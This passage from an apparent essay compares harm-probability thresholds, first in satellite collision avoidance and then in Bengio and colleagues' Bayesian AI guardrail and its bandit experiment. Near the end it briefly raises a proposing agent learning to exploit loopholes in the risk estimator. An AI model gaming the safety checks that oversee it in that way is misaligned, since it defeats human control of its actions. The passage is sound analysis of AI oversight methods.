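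But E-admissibility doesn't require the operator to use the same distribution for every ticket. The operator could refuse ticket 17 because of one distribution, ticket 52 because of another, and so on for all hundred. Each refusal is admissible when it is made, but the whole plan yields 0, whereas acting without the information would have yielded 8 under every distribution. Levi's suggestion of breaking ties by lower expected utility leads to this plan, because refusing always has the better worst case. So E-admissibility lets the operator gain from free information, or at least not lose by it, while Gamma-maximin without a commitment requires the loss. Adding a cautious tie-breaker removes this advantage.

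### What a limit on each result protects

Whether the threshold rule is irrational depends on its purpose. If the aim is to get as much benefit as possible while keeping the overall frequency of harm below 5%, applying the limit after each test result is a mistake. The total constraint achieves that aim better, and free information never makes it do worse.

A limit on each result can also protect people whom the test shows to be vulnerable. Suppose the action affects 1,000 people. Before the test, each faces a risk of 0.04, and the operator expects to harm 40 of them. After the test, the operator knows that 200 of them each face a risk of 0.2 and the other 800 are safe. A total constraint still allows the operator to expose all 1,000, even though the expected 40 victims will all come from the 200. A limit on each result forbids exposing the 200. If the operator exposes them anyway, they have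 a strong complaint, and the average risk of 0.04 across all 1,000 people does not answer it.

Someone with this aim can rationally accept the fall from 10 to 8 as the trade-off for protecting the vulnerable group. The rule's result in the three-action example is harder to defend. The bad-result group's risk falls from 0.2 to 0.05, but the risk to the other 800 people rises from zero to 0.05, and the expected number of victims rises from 40 to 50. The operator could have protected the first group while leaving the others with the standard action, which carried no risk for them.

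The larger practical problem is that the rule can give operators an incentive to avoid information. An operator who keeps the benefits and faces a limit on each result would give up as much as 2 units to avoid the free test, because without it the whole action stays within the limit. The vulnerable people then face the same risk as before, but nobody knows who they are. A regulator who wants the limit to protect them must also require the test and, more generally, specify what the operator has to find out before applying the rule.

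The ticket example has no such defence. After the draw, the operator has no evidence that ticket 17 is more dangerous than any other, so refusing it doesn't protect a group known or suspected to be vulnerable. The same holds if the tickets stand for people. Suppose the draw decides which of 100 villages gets a chemical plant, and exactly one village, nobody knows which, has ground that would make the plant leak. If village 17 is drawn, its people might object that their ground could be the bad one, but their risk before the draw was q₁₇/100, which is at most 0.01, and every other village's risk was also at most 0.01. A lottery that keeps everyone's risk that low seems fair, and refusing to build in whichever village it selects would mean giving up the plant to avoid a risk that every village had faced on equal terms.

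## Satellite collision warnings: one probability or an upper one

Satellite operators apply a limit on the probability of harm thousands of times a week. The harm is a collision with another satellite or a piece of debris, and the action they test is staying on course. If the probability is above the limit, the operator moves the satellite, so the default action is a manoeuvre. Most operators calculate the probability from a single distribution, which critics say makes badly tracked objects look safe.

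### From tracking data to a manoeuvre

Analysts use radar and telescope data to estimate each object's path, and a covariance matrix describes the likely size of the errors in each direction. They work in the encounter plane, which is perpendicular to the objects' relative velocity. There they combine the two objects' errors into one distribution for their relative position, and the two sizes into a circle of radius R. The collision probability is the probability that the true relative position falls inside this circle.

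Researchers supporting the Space Shuttle had developed this calculation by 1992. Before that, operators had only the estimated miss distance. They had to set the required distance so high that false alarms were common (Hejduk and Snow, 2024, *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*).

The handbook that NASA (2026) issued in August recommends a manoeuvre if the probability of a collision is above 1 in 10,000, or if the estimated miss distance is less than the combined radius of the two objects. The manoeuvre should reduce the probability to about 3 in a million, and it must not raise the probability of any other collision above 1 in 10,000.

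SpaceX's limit is about 330 times stricter. In a July report to the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) put it at 3 in 10 million, with additional criteria based on miss distance. Its Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, a yearly rate of about 36 per first-generation satellite and 46 per second-generation one.

Starlink satellites performed 148,696 collision-avoidance maneuvers in the previous six months, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) gives 144,404 for the six months before that, up from 50,666. That increase is hard to interpret because SpaceX had also lowered its limit, as de Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*.

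Hejduk and Snow found that NASA-protected satellites orbiting at 350 to 500 km each exceeded the 1 in 10,000 limit about eight times a year. Starlink's second-generation satellites manoeuvre roughly six times as often as that. The comparison is rough, because the satellites differ in size, orbit and tracking, but it suggests that lowering the limit by a given factor raises the number of manoeuvres by a much smaller factor.

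### How poor tracking lowers the probability

Suppose the combined radius R is 20 m, the estimated miss distance d is 200 m, and the position errors are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ in both directions of the encounter plane. If σ is much larger than R, the probability density hardly varies across the circle. The collision probability is then roughly the circle's area times the density at its centre:

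$$P \approx \pi R^2 \cdot \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\, e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)} = \frac{R^2}{2\sigma^2}\, e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

| Standard deviation σ | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.00003 |
| 100 m | 0.0027 |
| 141 m | 0.0037 |
| 500 m | 0.0007 |
| 1,000 m | 0.0002 |
| 5,000 m | 0.000008 |

With a tolerance ε of 0.0001, the satellite stays on course in the top and bottom rows, but for different reasons. At 50 m, the estimated miss distance is four standard deviations, which is good evidence that the objects will miss. At 5,000 m, the operator barely knows where the objects are, and the probability is low only because the circle is small compared with the area where the other object might pass.

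Engineers call this fall in probability "dilution". It is unrelated to the dilation in the ticket example and can occur with only one distribution. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, compare it to two cars in a large car park. If we know only that both are somewhere in the car park, they are probably not next to each other, but we have no evidence that they are far apart.

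If the tracking is bad enough, no estimate can trigger a manoeuvre, even one that points to a direct hit. With d = 0 the probability is R²/(2σ²), which is below the manoeuvre threshold of 1 in 10,000 once σ exceeds about 1,400 m.

### Taking the highest value

Now suppose the operator doesn't know σ and thinks it could be anywhere from 100 to 5,000 m. The credal set then contains one normal distribution for each value of σ. To find the upper probability, write x for 1/(2σ²), so that the collision probability is R²x·exp(−d²x). This is highest when x = 1/d², or σ = d/√2, which is about 141 m:

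$$\overline{P} = \frac{R^2}{e\,d^2} \approx 0.0037$$

The upper probability is 37 times the tolerance, so the threshold rule requires a manoeuvre, whereas an operator who used only σ = 5,000 m would stay on course.

Salvatore Alfano proposed using this maximum in 2005, but for a different reason. He argued that more tracking would shrink the errors, so an operator with poor data should consider the highest probability that better data could produce. Hejduk and colleagues object that new tracking usually changes the estimated miss distance as well.

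The example supports their objection. If σ really is 5,000 m, the estimate of 200 m is almost worthless. Better tracking with σ = 100 m would put the probability above the limit only if the new estimate were within about 325 m, which has about a 0.2% chance of happening. An operator who knows that σ is 5,000 m has a credal set with one member, and the threshold rule lets the satellite stay. The 0.0037 figure is relevant only if the operator has reason to doubt the reported σ.

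### The false confidence theorem

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, argue that the problem comes from using any probability distribution to describe ignorance about a fixed fact. If a faulty thruster pushed a satellite in a random direction, a stronger push would make a collision less likely. But poor tracking doesn't move the satellite, so it doesn't make a collision less likely. With bad data, neither a collision nor a miss deserves much confidence, but the two probabilities must add up to one, so a low probability of collision forces a high probability of a miss.

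Their theorem covers any method that turns data into a probability density for an unknown quantity θ, provided the density has a finite maximum for almost all possible data. Most Bayesian posteriors satisfy this. Choose any true value of θ and any numbers α and p between 0 and 1. There is then a set A that does not contain the true value, but for which:

$$\Pr\big(P(\theta \in A \mid \text{data}) \ge 1-\alpha\big) \ge p$$

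So there is always some false proposition to which the method will almost certainly assign a probability near 1. The proof uses a small region around the true value of θ. The region's probability is at most its size times the maximum density, so it is negligible if the region is small enough. The proposition that θ lies outside the region is false, but it receives all the remaining probability. The argument works for any amount of data.

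The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because any continuous distribution gives tiny regions tiny probabilities, and most of these regions are of no interest. Balch and colleagues accept that users have to check whether the affected propositions matter in each application. They do matter in satellite work, because the collision region is only metres wide, while position errors are usually hundreds of metres.

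The effect on missed collisions is easy to calculate. Suppose two objects are heading for a direct hit, and let D be the miss distance that the operator will estimate from the imperfect data. For normal errors in two dimensions, exp(−D²/(2σ²)) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The operator moves the satellite only if R²/(2σ²) times this number is above ε. The probability of failing to act is therefore:

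$$\Pr(\text{missed}) = \min\left(1, \frac{2\varepsilon\sigma^2}{R^2}\right)$$

This agrees with what Balch and colleagues found by generating random estimates. Under the earlier NASA limit they used, 4.4 in 10,000, an operator identifies 91.2% of direct hits as high risk when σ is 10 times R, 64.8% when it is 20 times R, and none when it is more than about 34 times R. For two small objects with a combined radius of 5 m, the operator cannot detect a collision until σ falls below 170 m. Balch and colleagues conclude that no single limit on the computed probability lets operators detect collisions with consistent reliability.

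The limit keeps the share of ignored encounters that end in collision below 1 in 10,000, provided that the tracking errors follow the stated distribution and that, before tracking, the other object was equally likely to pass through any part of the encounter plane. Under these assumptions, about eight in a million encounters like the example with σ = 5,000 m end in collision. The limit does not cap the share of collisions that operators miss.

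An operator deciding about a single encounter can reasonably care about the first of these frequencies, since a manoeuvre to avoid a risk of 8 in a million is seldom worthwhile. But if tracking were this poor for every object, the same collisions would be spread over more encounters. Each encounter would look safe, so operators would never manoeuvre and would suffer every collision.

### Catching more collisions

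Balch and colleagues propose drawing an ellipsoid around each object's estimated position, large enough to contain the true position at a chosen confidence level. The operator moves the satellite whenever the two ellipsoids overlap. The rule depends on whether a collision is possible given the data, so larger errors lead to more manoeuvres. If the errors are normal and unbiased, ellipsoids that extend four standard deviations keep the probability of missing a real collision to at most 0.23%.

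Hejduk and Snow describe a "collision plausibility" measure from Delande and colleagues, under which any plausible collision warrants action. Elkantassi and Davison agree that the usual probability understates risk, and they recommend presuming a collision until a confidence interval for the miss distance rules it out.

The table compares four rules when the combined radius is 20 m and the objects are heading for a direct hit. Each figure is the probability that the operator fails to act. The upper probability is taken over all σ from 100 to 5,000 m, and the overlap rule uses one combined region extending three standard deviations.

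| True σ | Computed probability, limit 1 in 10,000 | Upper probability, limit 1 in 10,000 | Computed probability, limit 3 in 10 million | Overlap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 2% | about 0% | below 0.01% | about 1% |
| 1,000 m | 50% | 48% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| 5,000 m | 100% | 97% | 3.8% | about 1% |

The upper probability hardly helps when tracking is poor. It exceeds the limit only if the estimated miss distance is below about 1.2 km, but with σ = 5,000 m the estimate is usually several kilometres even when the objects are on course for a direct hit. The threshold rule limits the risk of each ignored encounter, but not the share of collisions missed. Balch and colleagues suspected that Alfano's maximum would not solve this problem, though they left the question open.

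SpaceX's limit results in a much smaller share of missed collisions, even though it applies to a single probability. The share still rises with σ², but a limit this low keeps it small over a wide range of σ. An operator who knows the largest likely σ can choose ε to keep the share below any chosen figure. Balch and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they call the pursuit of very small probabilities unproductive.

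Catching more collisions requires more manoeuvres. With σ = 5,000 m, SpaceX's limit requires one whenever the estimated miss distance is below about 12.8 km, and the overlap rule requires one below about 15 km. Using a different measure of risk can't avoid this trade-off. To catch 90% of direct hits with errors this large, an operator has to act on every estimate within about 10.7 km, or on an equally large area of some other shape. Better tracking reduces both missed collisions and unnecessary manoeuvres, so Balch and colleagues advise operators to collect more data before moving, if there is time.

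### The case against acting on the worst case

NASA's analysts presume that two objects will miss each other unless good data show otherwise. Hejduk and colleagues point out that manoeuvres risk stuck thrusters and other mechanical failures, and interrupt scientific observations. Manoeuvres also use fuel, and large ones can shorten a satellite's life. According to NASA's handbook, a manoeuvre can create new close approaches, and two operators who both try to avoid the same collision may steer into each other.

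Poor data also make it hard to plan a useful manoeuvre. In the example, the operator could meet the limit on the upper probability by increasing the estimated miss distance from 200 m to about 1.2 km. But if σ is 5,000 m, this reduces the collision probability by only about 3%. To bring the upper probability down to NASA's post-manoeuvre target, the operator would need an estimated miss distance of about 6.8 km. If the operator knew that σ was 100 m, about 420 m would be enough.

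Hejduk and Snow measured the burden using warnings that NASA received from October 2018 to December 2023. They studied 12 satellites at 600 to 800 km and 16 at 350 to 500 km. The table gives events per satellite per year, based on the data available one day before closest approach. In this test, the overlap rule used a combined region of three standard deviations.

| Altitude | Computed probability above 1 in 10,000 | Extra events if using maximum probability | Events under the overlap rule |
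|---|---|---|---|
| 600–800 km | 1.14 | 1.13 | 78 |
| 350–500 km | 7.83 | 3.54 | 247 |

The overlap rule would require a manoeuvre every day or two at the lower altitude, which Hejduk and Snow consider more than operators could handle. But they think operators could probably handle the extra events from the maximum probability, so the objection about too many manoeuvres is much weaker for that rule. Adding fewer events is not necessarily a reason to use the maximum probability, though, since it also did little to catch direct hits when tracking was poor.

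An earlier test by Hejduk and colleagues covered about 11,000 events from 2017 and 2018, involving 12 NASA satellites near 700 km. One day before closest approach, 33 of the events with diluted probabilities required action. Using the maximum probability raised that number to 75, and using an overlap rule raised it to 335. They thought the rise to 75 might be manageable at the time, but not after a new radar increased the number of tracked objects three- to tenfold.

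Neither test shows how many collisions the stricter rules would prevent. Collisions are too rare for Hejduk and Snow to have calculated how often a rule misses one. They suggest combining a rule's detection rate with a model of the satellite's lifetime risk. If the lifetime risk from tracked objects is 4 in 10,000 and the rule detects 90% of collisions, the remaining risk is 4 in 100,000. An operator can then weigh the reduction in risk against the number of manoeuvres.

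NASA's analysts also argue that operators already accept a much larger risk from debris too small to track. Hejduk and Snow cite a NASA model of low Earth orbit with 300,000 objects of at least 1 cm, large enough to disable a satellite. Trackers follow only about 25,000 of them. It therefore seems inconsistent to demand large manoeuvres to avoid poorly tracked objects when operators can do nothing about the untracked 92%.

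This puts the benefit in proportion, but unavoidable risk does not justify accepting risk that a manoeuvre could remove. The decision should depend on how much risk each manoeuvre removes, its drawbacks, and how severe a collision would be. Most of the extra events in the 2024 test involved objects whose collision would have produced at least 100 fragments larger than 5 cm, endangering other satellites too.

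### What operators have adopted

NASA still recommends comparing the computed probability with a limit of 1 in 10,000. Its handbook describes Alfano's method and the approach of Balch and colleagues as more conservative, and encourages operators who want to take less risk to use such methods. It also advises operators to check whether the data are good enough to justify a manoeuvre. According to *risk metrics*, the commercial service Satcat flags diluted cases and reports the maximum probability next to the ordinary one.

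Some European operators do use an upper probability. Hejduk and Snow describe the French space agency's method in *Satellite Conjunction “Probability,” “Possibility,” and “Plausibility”*. Analysts at the agency, CNES, multiply each object's covariance matrix by a range of factors, such as 0.5 to 3, and calculate a collision probability for every combination. They apply the threshold rule by recommending a manoeuvre if any of these probabilities is above the limit. CNES raised its limit when it adopted this method, for example from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000.

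The European Union's tracking partnership, EU SST (2024), uses the same idea and calls it "scaled PoC" (probability of collision). It takes the highest probability over a realistic range of factors, which its software calculates from earlier warnings about the same encounter. The credal set is therefore based on evidence about how wrong the reported errors tend to be.

NASA's analysts have developed an alternative that weights the factors. They use each object's tracking history to estimate how often its covariance matrix is wrong and by how much, then calculate a distribution of collision probabilities from these estimates. A manoeuvre is appropriate if more than a chosen share of that distribution, such as 15%, is above the limit. When the tracking history is long, this avoids giving an unlikely error the same influence as a common one, but CNES's method requires only a range for the factors.

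A realistic range of factors can reverse the decision in the original example. If the reported σ is 5,000 m and the factors run from 0.5 to 3, the true σ lies between about 3,500 and 8,700 m. The upper probability is then about 0.000016 instead of 0.0037, and the satellite stays on course. This version of the rule protects against misreported tracking errors, but not against large errors that are reported correctly.

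The French rule can be more permissive than NASA's. If the reported σ is 1,000 m, the computed probability is about 2 in 10,000, which is above NASA's limit, so the satellite would have to manoeuvre. The upper probability under the French method is about 3.8 in 10,000, which is below the looser French limit of 5 in 10,000, so the satellite would stay on course. A Starlink satellite would manoeuvre whether σ was 1,000 m or 5,000 m, because even the 8 in a million computed for 5,000 m is well above SpaceX's limit.

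## The exploding bandit: an experiment with an AI guardrail

Bengio and colleagues build their credal set from the data that an AI agent collects, whereas CNES builds its set by scaling the reported tracking errors up and down. Their guardrail starts with a list of rival theories, each of which has a starting weight, called its prior, and gives probabilities for everything the agent might observe. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability that the theory gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The resulting weights are the posterior. The guardrail refuses an action if the probability of harm exceeds the limit ε under the most alarming theory that is still plausible.

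Among thousands of theories, at least one with a tiny posterior probability will nearly always imply that the action is dangerous, so the guardrail's decisions depend heavily on which theories count as plausible. Bengio and colleagues define plausibility in two ways, depending on how the data arise. In each case they prove that, under certain conditions, the guardrail's estimate of the probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability.

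### Independent data

The simpler proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. P(τ | D) is the posterior probability of theory τ given the data D, and h(τ) is the probability of harm under τ if the agent takes the action. The guardrail finds the theory τ̃ that maximizes P(τ | D) h(τ), and refuses the action if h(τ̃) is above the limit ε.

Suppose that the true theory τ* is on the list with a prior above zero, and that no two theories are the same distribution. A theorem of the mathematician Joseph Doob then implies that the posterior of τ* tends to one as data accumulate. From some point on, no other theory has a higher posterior, and therefore:

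$$P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tilde\tau \mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tau^*)$$

The left inequality holds because τ* has the highest posterior, and the right one because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ* | D) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*), which is the bound.

The theorem's main weakness is that it guarantees the bound only "from some point on", without giving the number of observations needed to reach that point. Once the true theory has nearly all the posterior probability, an ordinary weighted average would be about right too. An agent's observations are also seldom independent, because what it sees depends on what it has already learned and done.

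### Data that depend on the past

For the general case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest. They keep a theory if it holds at least a share α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. Writing P₁, P₂ and so on for the ranked posteriors, the nth theory stays if:

$$P_n \ge \alpha\,(P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_n)$$

The guardrail then applies the threshold rule, using these theories (the α set) as its credal set. Every theory ranked above the nth has a posterior at least as large, so the nth theory's share is at most 1/n, and the set has at most 1/α members. If α is above 0.5, the set contains only the most probable theory.

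The guarantee involves a probability of error, δ. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof follows the quantity W, which is one divided by the posterior of the true theory. Let P* be that posterior now, and let p*(z) and pⱼ(z) be the probabilities that the true theory and theory j give to the next observation z. The expected value of W after that observation is:

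$$E[W_{t+1}] = \sum_z p^*(z)\,\frac{\sum_j P_j\,p_j(z)}{P^*\,p^*(z)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{P^*} = W_t$$

The factor p*(z) cancels, and the remaining probabilities add up to at most one, so W doesn't rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price. If the price had more than a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, an investor could profit on average by buying at the start and selling when it reached that value, which is impossible for a price that doesn't rise on average.

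With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. This product is greater than α, and any theory whose posterior is at least α passes the test for the set because the sum on the right side of the test is at most one.

The guarantee covers every step at once, so δ applies once to the whole run, while the risk allowed by ε accumulates with each action. The bound on the posterior is not needlessly loose, at least in general. Suppose the true theory gave the first observation a probability of 0.05 and its rival gave it a probability of one. That observation cuts the true theory's odds against its rival to a twentieth of their previous value, and if the two theories make the same predictions afterwards, no later data can restore those odds.

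### When the maximum is less cautious than the average

It sounds as though the maximum over a set of theories must be at least as cautious as an average. It need not be, because the average includes every theory and the α set leaves some out. Take four theories:

| Theory | Posterior | Share of itself and likelier theories | Probability of harm | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
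| 2 | 0.25 | 0.294 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The posterior average is the sum of the last column, 0.0566. At α = 0.2 the set contains theories 1 and 2, and its upper probability of harm is 0.004. With a limit of 0.01, a guardrail that uses the posterior average would refuse the action, but the one meant to be more cautious, which uses the upper probability, would permit it. At α = 0.1 theory 3 joins the set and the upper probability rises to 0.3. The rule for independent data also picks theory 3, which has the largest product.

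The theorem gives some indication of this. If all four theories had a prior of 0.25, α = 0.2 would require δ above 0.8, so the guaranteed probability that the true theory stays in the set would be about 20%. At α = 0.1, it rises to about 60%. Raising it to 95% requires α below 0.0125, which brings in all four theories and gives an upper probability of 0.5.

The set also depends on how the theories are listed. If theory 3 is replaced with two identical copies, each with a posterior of 0.05, neither copy qualifies at α = 0.1. The upper probability then drops from 0.3 back to 0.004, although the world and the evidence are the same. The average stays at 0.0566. Because each copy also has half the prior, the guarantee requires α to be half as large, but an engineer who picked α by trial and error could easily miss this.

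Averages have a weakness too. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) examines it in a related setting. Developers often train a language model to earn rewards while penalising it for straying too far from a trusted model's behaviour. If the trusted model is a Bayesian prediction of what a reliable person would do, the penalty can fail to prevent bad behaviour. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the principle in their title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do", which is closer in spirit to the unanimity test.

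### Ten arms and an explosion

In machine learning, a bandit is a simulated slot machine with several arms whose rewards an agent has to discover. Bengio and colleagues built one that has ten arms and can explode. Each arm has ten features, switched on or off at random, which the agent can see. Ten hidden weights, each 0 or 1, determine which features count toward the reward. An arm's mean reward is the number of its switched-on features that have a weight of 1, and every pull adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists of weights is a theory, and all of them start with the same prior.

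An episode lasts at most 25 pulls. It ends early if the guardrail refuses all ten arms, so the default action is to stop. It also ends if a single reward exceeds a fixed level, which sets off the explosion and counts as a death. Bengio and colleagues tied harm to high rewards to imitate cases in which something the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. They set the level at the average mean reward of the best arm, about 4.1. The table shows what this implies for someone who pulls the same arm throughout an episode.

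| Arm's mean reward | Probability of explosion per pull | Probability of death within 25 pulls | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 2% | 25 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 36% | 41 |
| 3 | 0.136 | 97% | 22 |
| 4 | 0.46 | nearly 100% | 9 |

Pursuing high rewards too greedily reduces the total reward in this experiment, because an explosion ends the rewards. If a guardrail knew the hidden weights, a limit of 0.1 would permit arms with a mean of 2 or less. These include the most lucrative kind in the table, so it would be hard to argue that this limit ignores benefits. A limit of 0.01 would permit only arms with a mean of 1 or less. This gives up 16 units of reward and lowers the probability of death by 34 percentage points, which is worthwhile if a death is at least as bad as losing 47 units, in addition to the rewards that the explosion cuts off.

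Bengio and colleagues point out that if every action had a harm probability of 0.1, the probability of death over 25 steps would be about 93%. Mean rewards in this bandit are whole numbers, so no arm is that close to the limit, and pulling the worst permitted arm at every step gives a 36% probability of death. Another bandit might have an arm at exactly 0.1, so keeping the probability of death per episode to 5% in general would require a limit of about 0.002 per pull.

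### Deaths and rewards

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails at several limits. One used the true weights, which a real guardrail would not know, so it was an ordinary chance constraint under the true distribution. Another used the posterior average. The other two used the bounds. The assumptions of the bound for independent data did not hold, because the agent changes its behaviour as it learns and different weights can give all ten arms the same payouts.

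With the true weights, deaths were close to zero at small limits and frequent at a limit of 0.1, consistent with the 36% in the table. The posterior average also prevented deaths at small limits and allowed many at larger ones, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

The results for the α set depended heavily on α. With α close to one, the guardrail rarely refused anything and the agent often died. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at a limit of 0.1 it began to reduce reward because early explosions left less time to earn any. With α close to zero, the guardrail refused almost every action even at the larger limits, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α in between, the guardrail performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the opposite. The guardrail for independent data was about as conservative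 as the α set with a low α.

The α set did poorly in this experiment. Where the guardrail was useful, it had no consistent advantage over a plain average, and it refused nearly everything at the settings that gave a meaningful guarantee. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so a δ of 0.05 requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

We can calculate how often this guardrail blocks every arm at the start. Before the first pull, all 1,024 theories have the same posterior, and with α that small they are all in the set. Under the theory that predicts the most harm, every feature adds to the reward, so an arm passes a limit of 0.1 only if it has at most two features switched on. Few arms do. In about 57% of episodes, none of the ten arms qualifies and the episode ends before the agent acts. With a limit of 0.01, this happens in about 90% of episodes. A guardrail that averages over the theories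 can permit arms with up to four features at a limit of 0.1, and finds at least one such arm about 99% of the time.

Even when the agent can start, it learns slowly, because an arm with two features switched on gives evidence about only two of the ten weights.

A large α fails for the opposite reason. Before the first pull, all 1,024 theories are equally probable, and the set contains ten of them at α = 0.1 and one when α is above 0.5. The tie-breaking method determines which theories are included.

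In a separate test, the agent pulled arms at random, with no refusals and no explosions, and Bengio and colleagues checked how often the guardrail's figure was above the true probability of harm. For larger values of α, it was too high far more often than the theorem guarantees, but the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds 1/1,024. The overestimates came from safer arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave a figure that was too low, which is a serious flaw because a safety device most needs to avoid underestimating harm when the danger is high. This probably happened because dangerous arms give unusually high rewards, and most theories predict more ordinary rewards until the data show otherwise.

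### Untried actions

An agent with more than 25 pulls would learn more, but some of the caution would remain however long it ran. A theory could agree with the true one about everything the agent has seen, yet make one untried action certain to cause a disaster. Only trying that action can lower the theory's posterior relative to the true theory's. If its prior is a thousandth of the true theory's and the data eliminate all the others, its posterior stays at about 0.001 until the action is tried. The average probability of harm is then about 0.001, so a guardrail that limits this average to 0.01 permits the action. An α set with α = 0.0005 still includes the false theory, so the threshold rule never permits the action.

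Larger lists of theories make this worse. Suppose the prior halves with each additional bit needed to describe a theory, and the true theory takes 1,000 bits. With a δ of 0.05, α would have to be smaller than 10⁻³⁰², and almost any alarming theory that fits the data would probably pass such a test.

The agent can't safely test for itself whether the untried action is harmful. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies bandits in which one action can be arbitrarily harmful, so later successes may never make up for a bad experiment. Bengio and colleagues suggest relying on a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. If a person takes the untried action and nothing happens, that refutes the theory that predicted harm.

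*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) develops this idea. Its agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of high rewards, the agent has much to lose and little to gain from anything unfamiliar. A mentor takes control whenever the expected value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or lower. If L is 1,000 and the plan otherwise earns the top reward, this happens once the average probability of lasting disaster reaches about 0.002. The agent's rule is therefore closer to a limit on the average probability than to the threshold rule, and its caution comes from the large L.

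The mentor also takes over at random, so that the agent can learn from the mentor's choices. A stretch of mentoring starts with probability about 0.1 at step 1,000 and 0.01 at step one million. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the share of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor tends to zero. They also prove a safety result, roughly that the agent, when acting alone, won't cause any simply describable kind of event before a mentor has.

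Handing over to a mentor addresses overcautiousness, since the default is now to let somebody competent carry on instead of stopping. The mentor must be available and safe, but needs to know only one safe action at each point, not recognise every dangerous one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) has the agent act alone only in states close to those it has already asked about. The number of requests for help matters a good deal in practice, because a surgical robot that needs a surgeon beside it for every operation saves the surgeon little time.

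### Too many theories to list

The bandit experiment involves few enough theories that a computer can calculate every posterior exactly. In a post introducing the paper by Bengio and colleagues, a co-author describes the paper as "maths plus some toy experiments" and agrees that getting a reliable posterior for the real world is the hard part.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose training a neural network to approximate the exact posterior. This "Scientist AI" would explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own, and it could check the actions that other AI systems propose. They expect its estimates to approach the exact posterior as developers give it more computing power.

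The α set is harder to approximate than the posterior because it depends on improbable theories. If a computer draws 1,000 theories at random according to their posteriors, it has about a 90% chance of missing a theory with a posterior of 0.0001. Missing that theory hardly affects an average, but it could be the only one that would have caused a refusal.

Bengio also asks how to make sure that the agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. A capable agent could exploit errors in the credal set much more effectively than a vehicle's planner does.

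### When every theory is wrong

Both guarantees assume that the true theory is on the list. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which it isn't. A fair coin is tossed repeatedly, but the only two theories with a prior above zero give heads a probability of p and 1 − p, where p is above a half. The posterior keeps swinging between the two, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each.

Suppose that p is 0.7, heads is harmful, and the guardrail's limit is 0.4. The true probability of harm is 0.5, so the guardrail should always refuse. But six more tails than heads reduce the 0.7 theory's posterior to 0.006. With α = 0.01, the set then contains only the 0.3 theory, so the guardrail permits the action. After 100 tosses, tails are ahead by six or more almost a third of the time.

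More often the posterior does settle, but on the wrong theory. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that it concentrates on the theory closest to the truth in relative entropy, a measure of how well a theory predicts the data as a whole, and that more data generally doesn't fix the problem. A theory can be close in this sense and still be badly wrong about harm. Suppose each observation consists of a fair coin toss and an independent check for harm, which occurs 1% of the time. One theory is right about the coin but puts the probability of harm at 0.1%, while another is right about harm but puts the probability of heads at 0.6. After 1,000 observations, the data will typically favour the first theory by several hundred to one because it predicts the coin better, even though it understates harm tenfold.

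Taking a maximum doesn't help if every theory has the same error. In the bandit, all 1,024 theories assume that the noise has a standard deviation of one. If the true value were two, an arm with a mean reward of 2 would explode with probability 0.15 per pull instead of 0.018. Yet if that arm has only two features switched on, no theory gives it an explosion probability above 0.018. A guardrail with a limit of 0.1 would therefore permit the pull at any value of α.

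Jewson describes a partial remedy, raising to a power below one the probability that each theory assigns to the data, before applying Bayes' rule. The posterior then responds less strongly to evidence, so the α set discards theories more slowly. In the four-theory example, with equal priors and a power of a half, the posteriors become about 0.43, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.12. At α = 0.1 the fourth theory now qualifies, and the upper probability of harm rises from 0.3 to 0.5. This protects against dropping a good theory too early but leads to more refusals, and it can't supply a theory missing from the list. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) accept this limit for a later guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, where they define the guardrail's safety relative to the posterior rather than the truth.

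### Tampering with the record of harm

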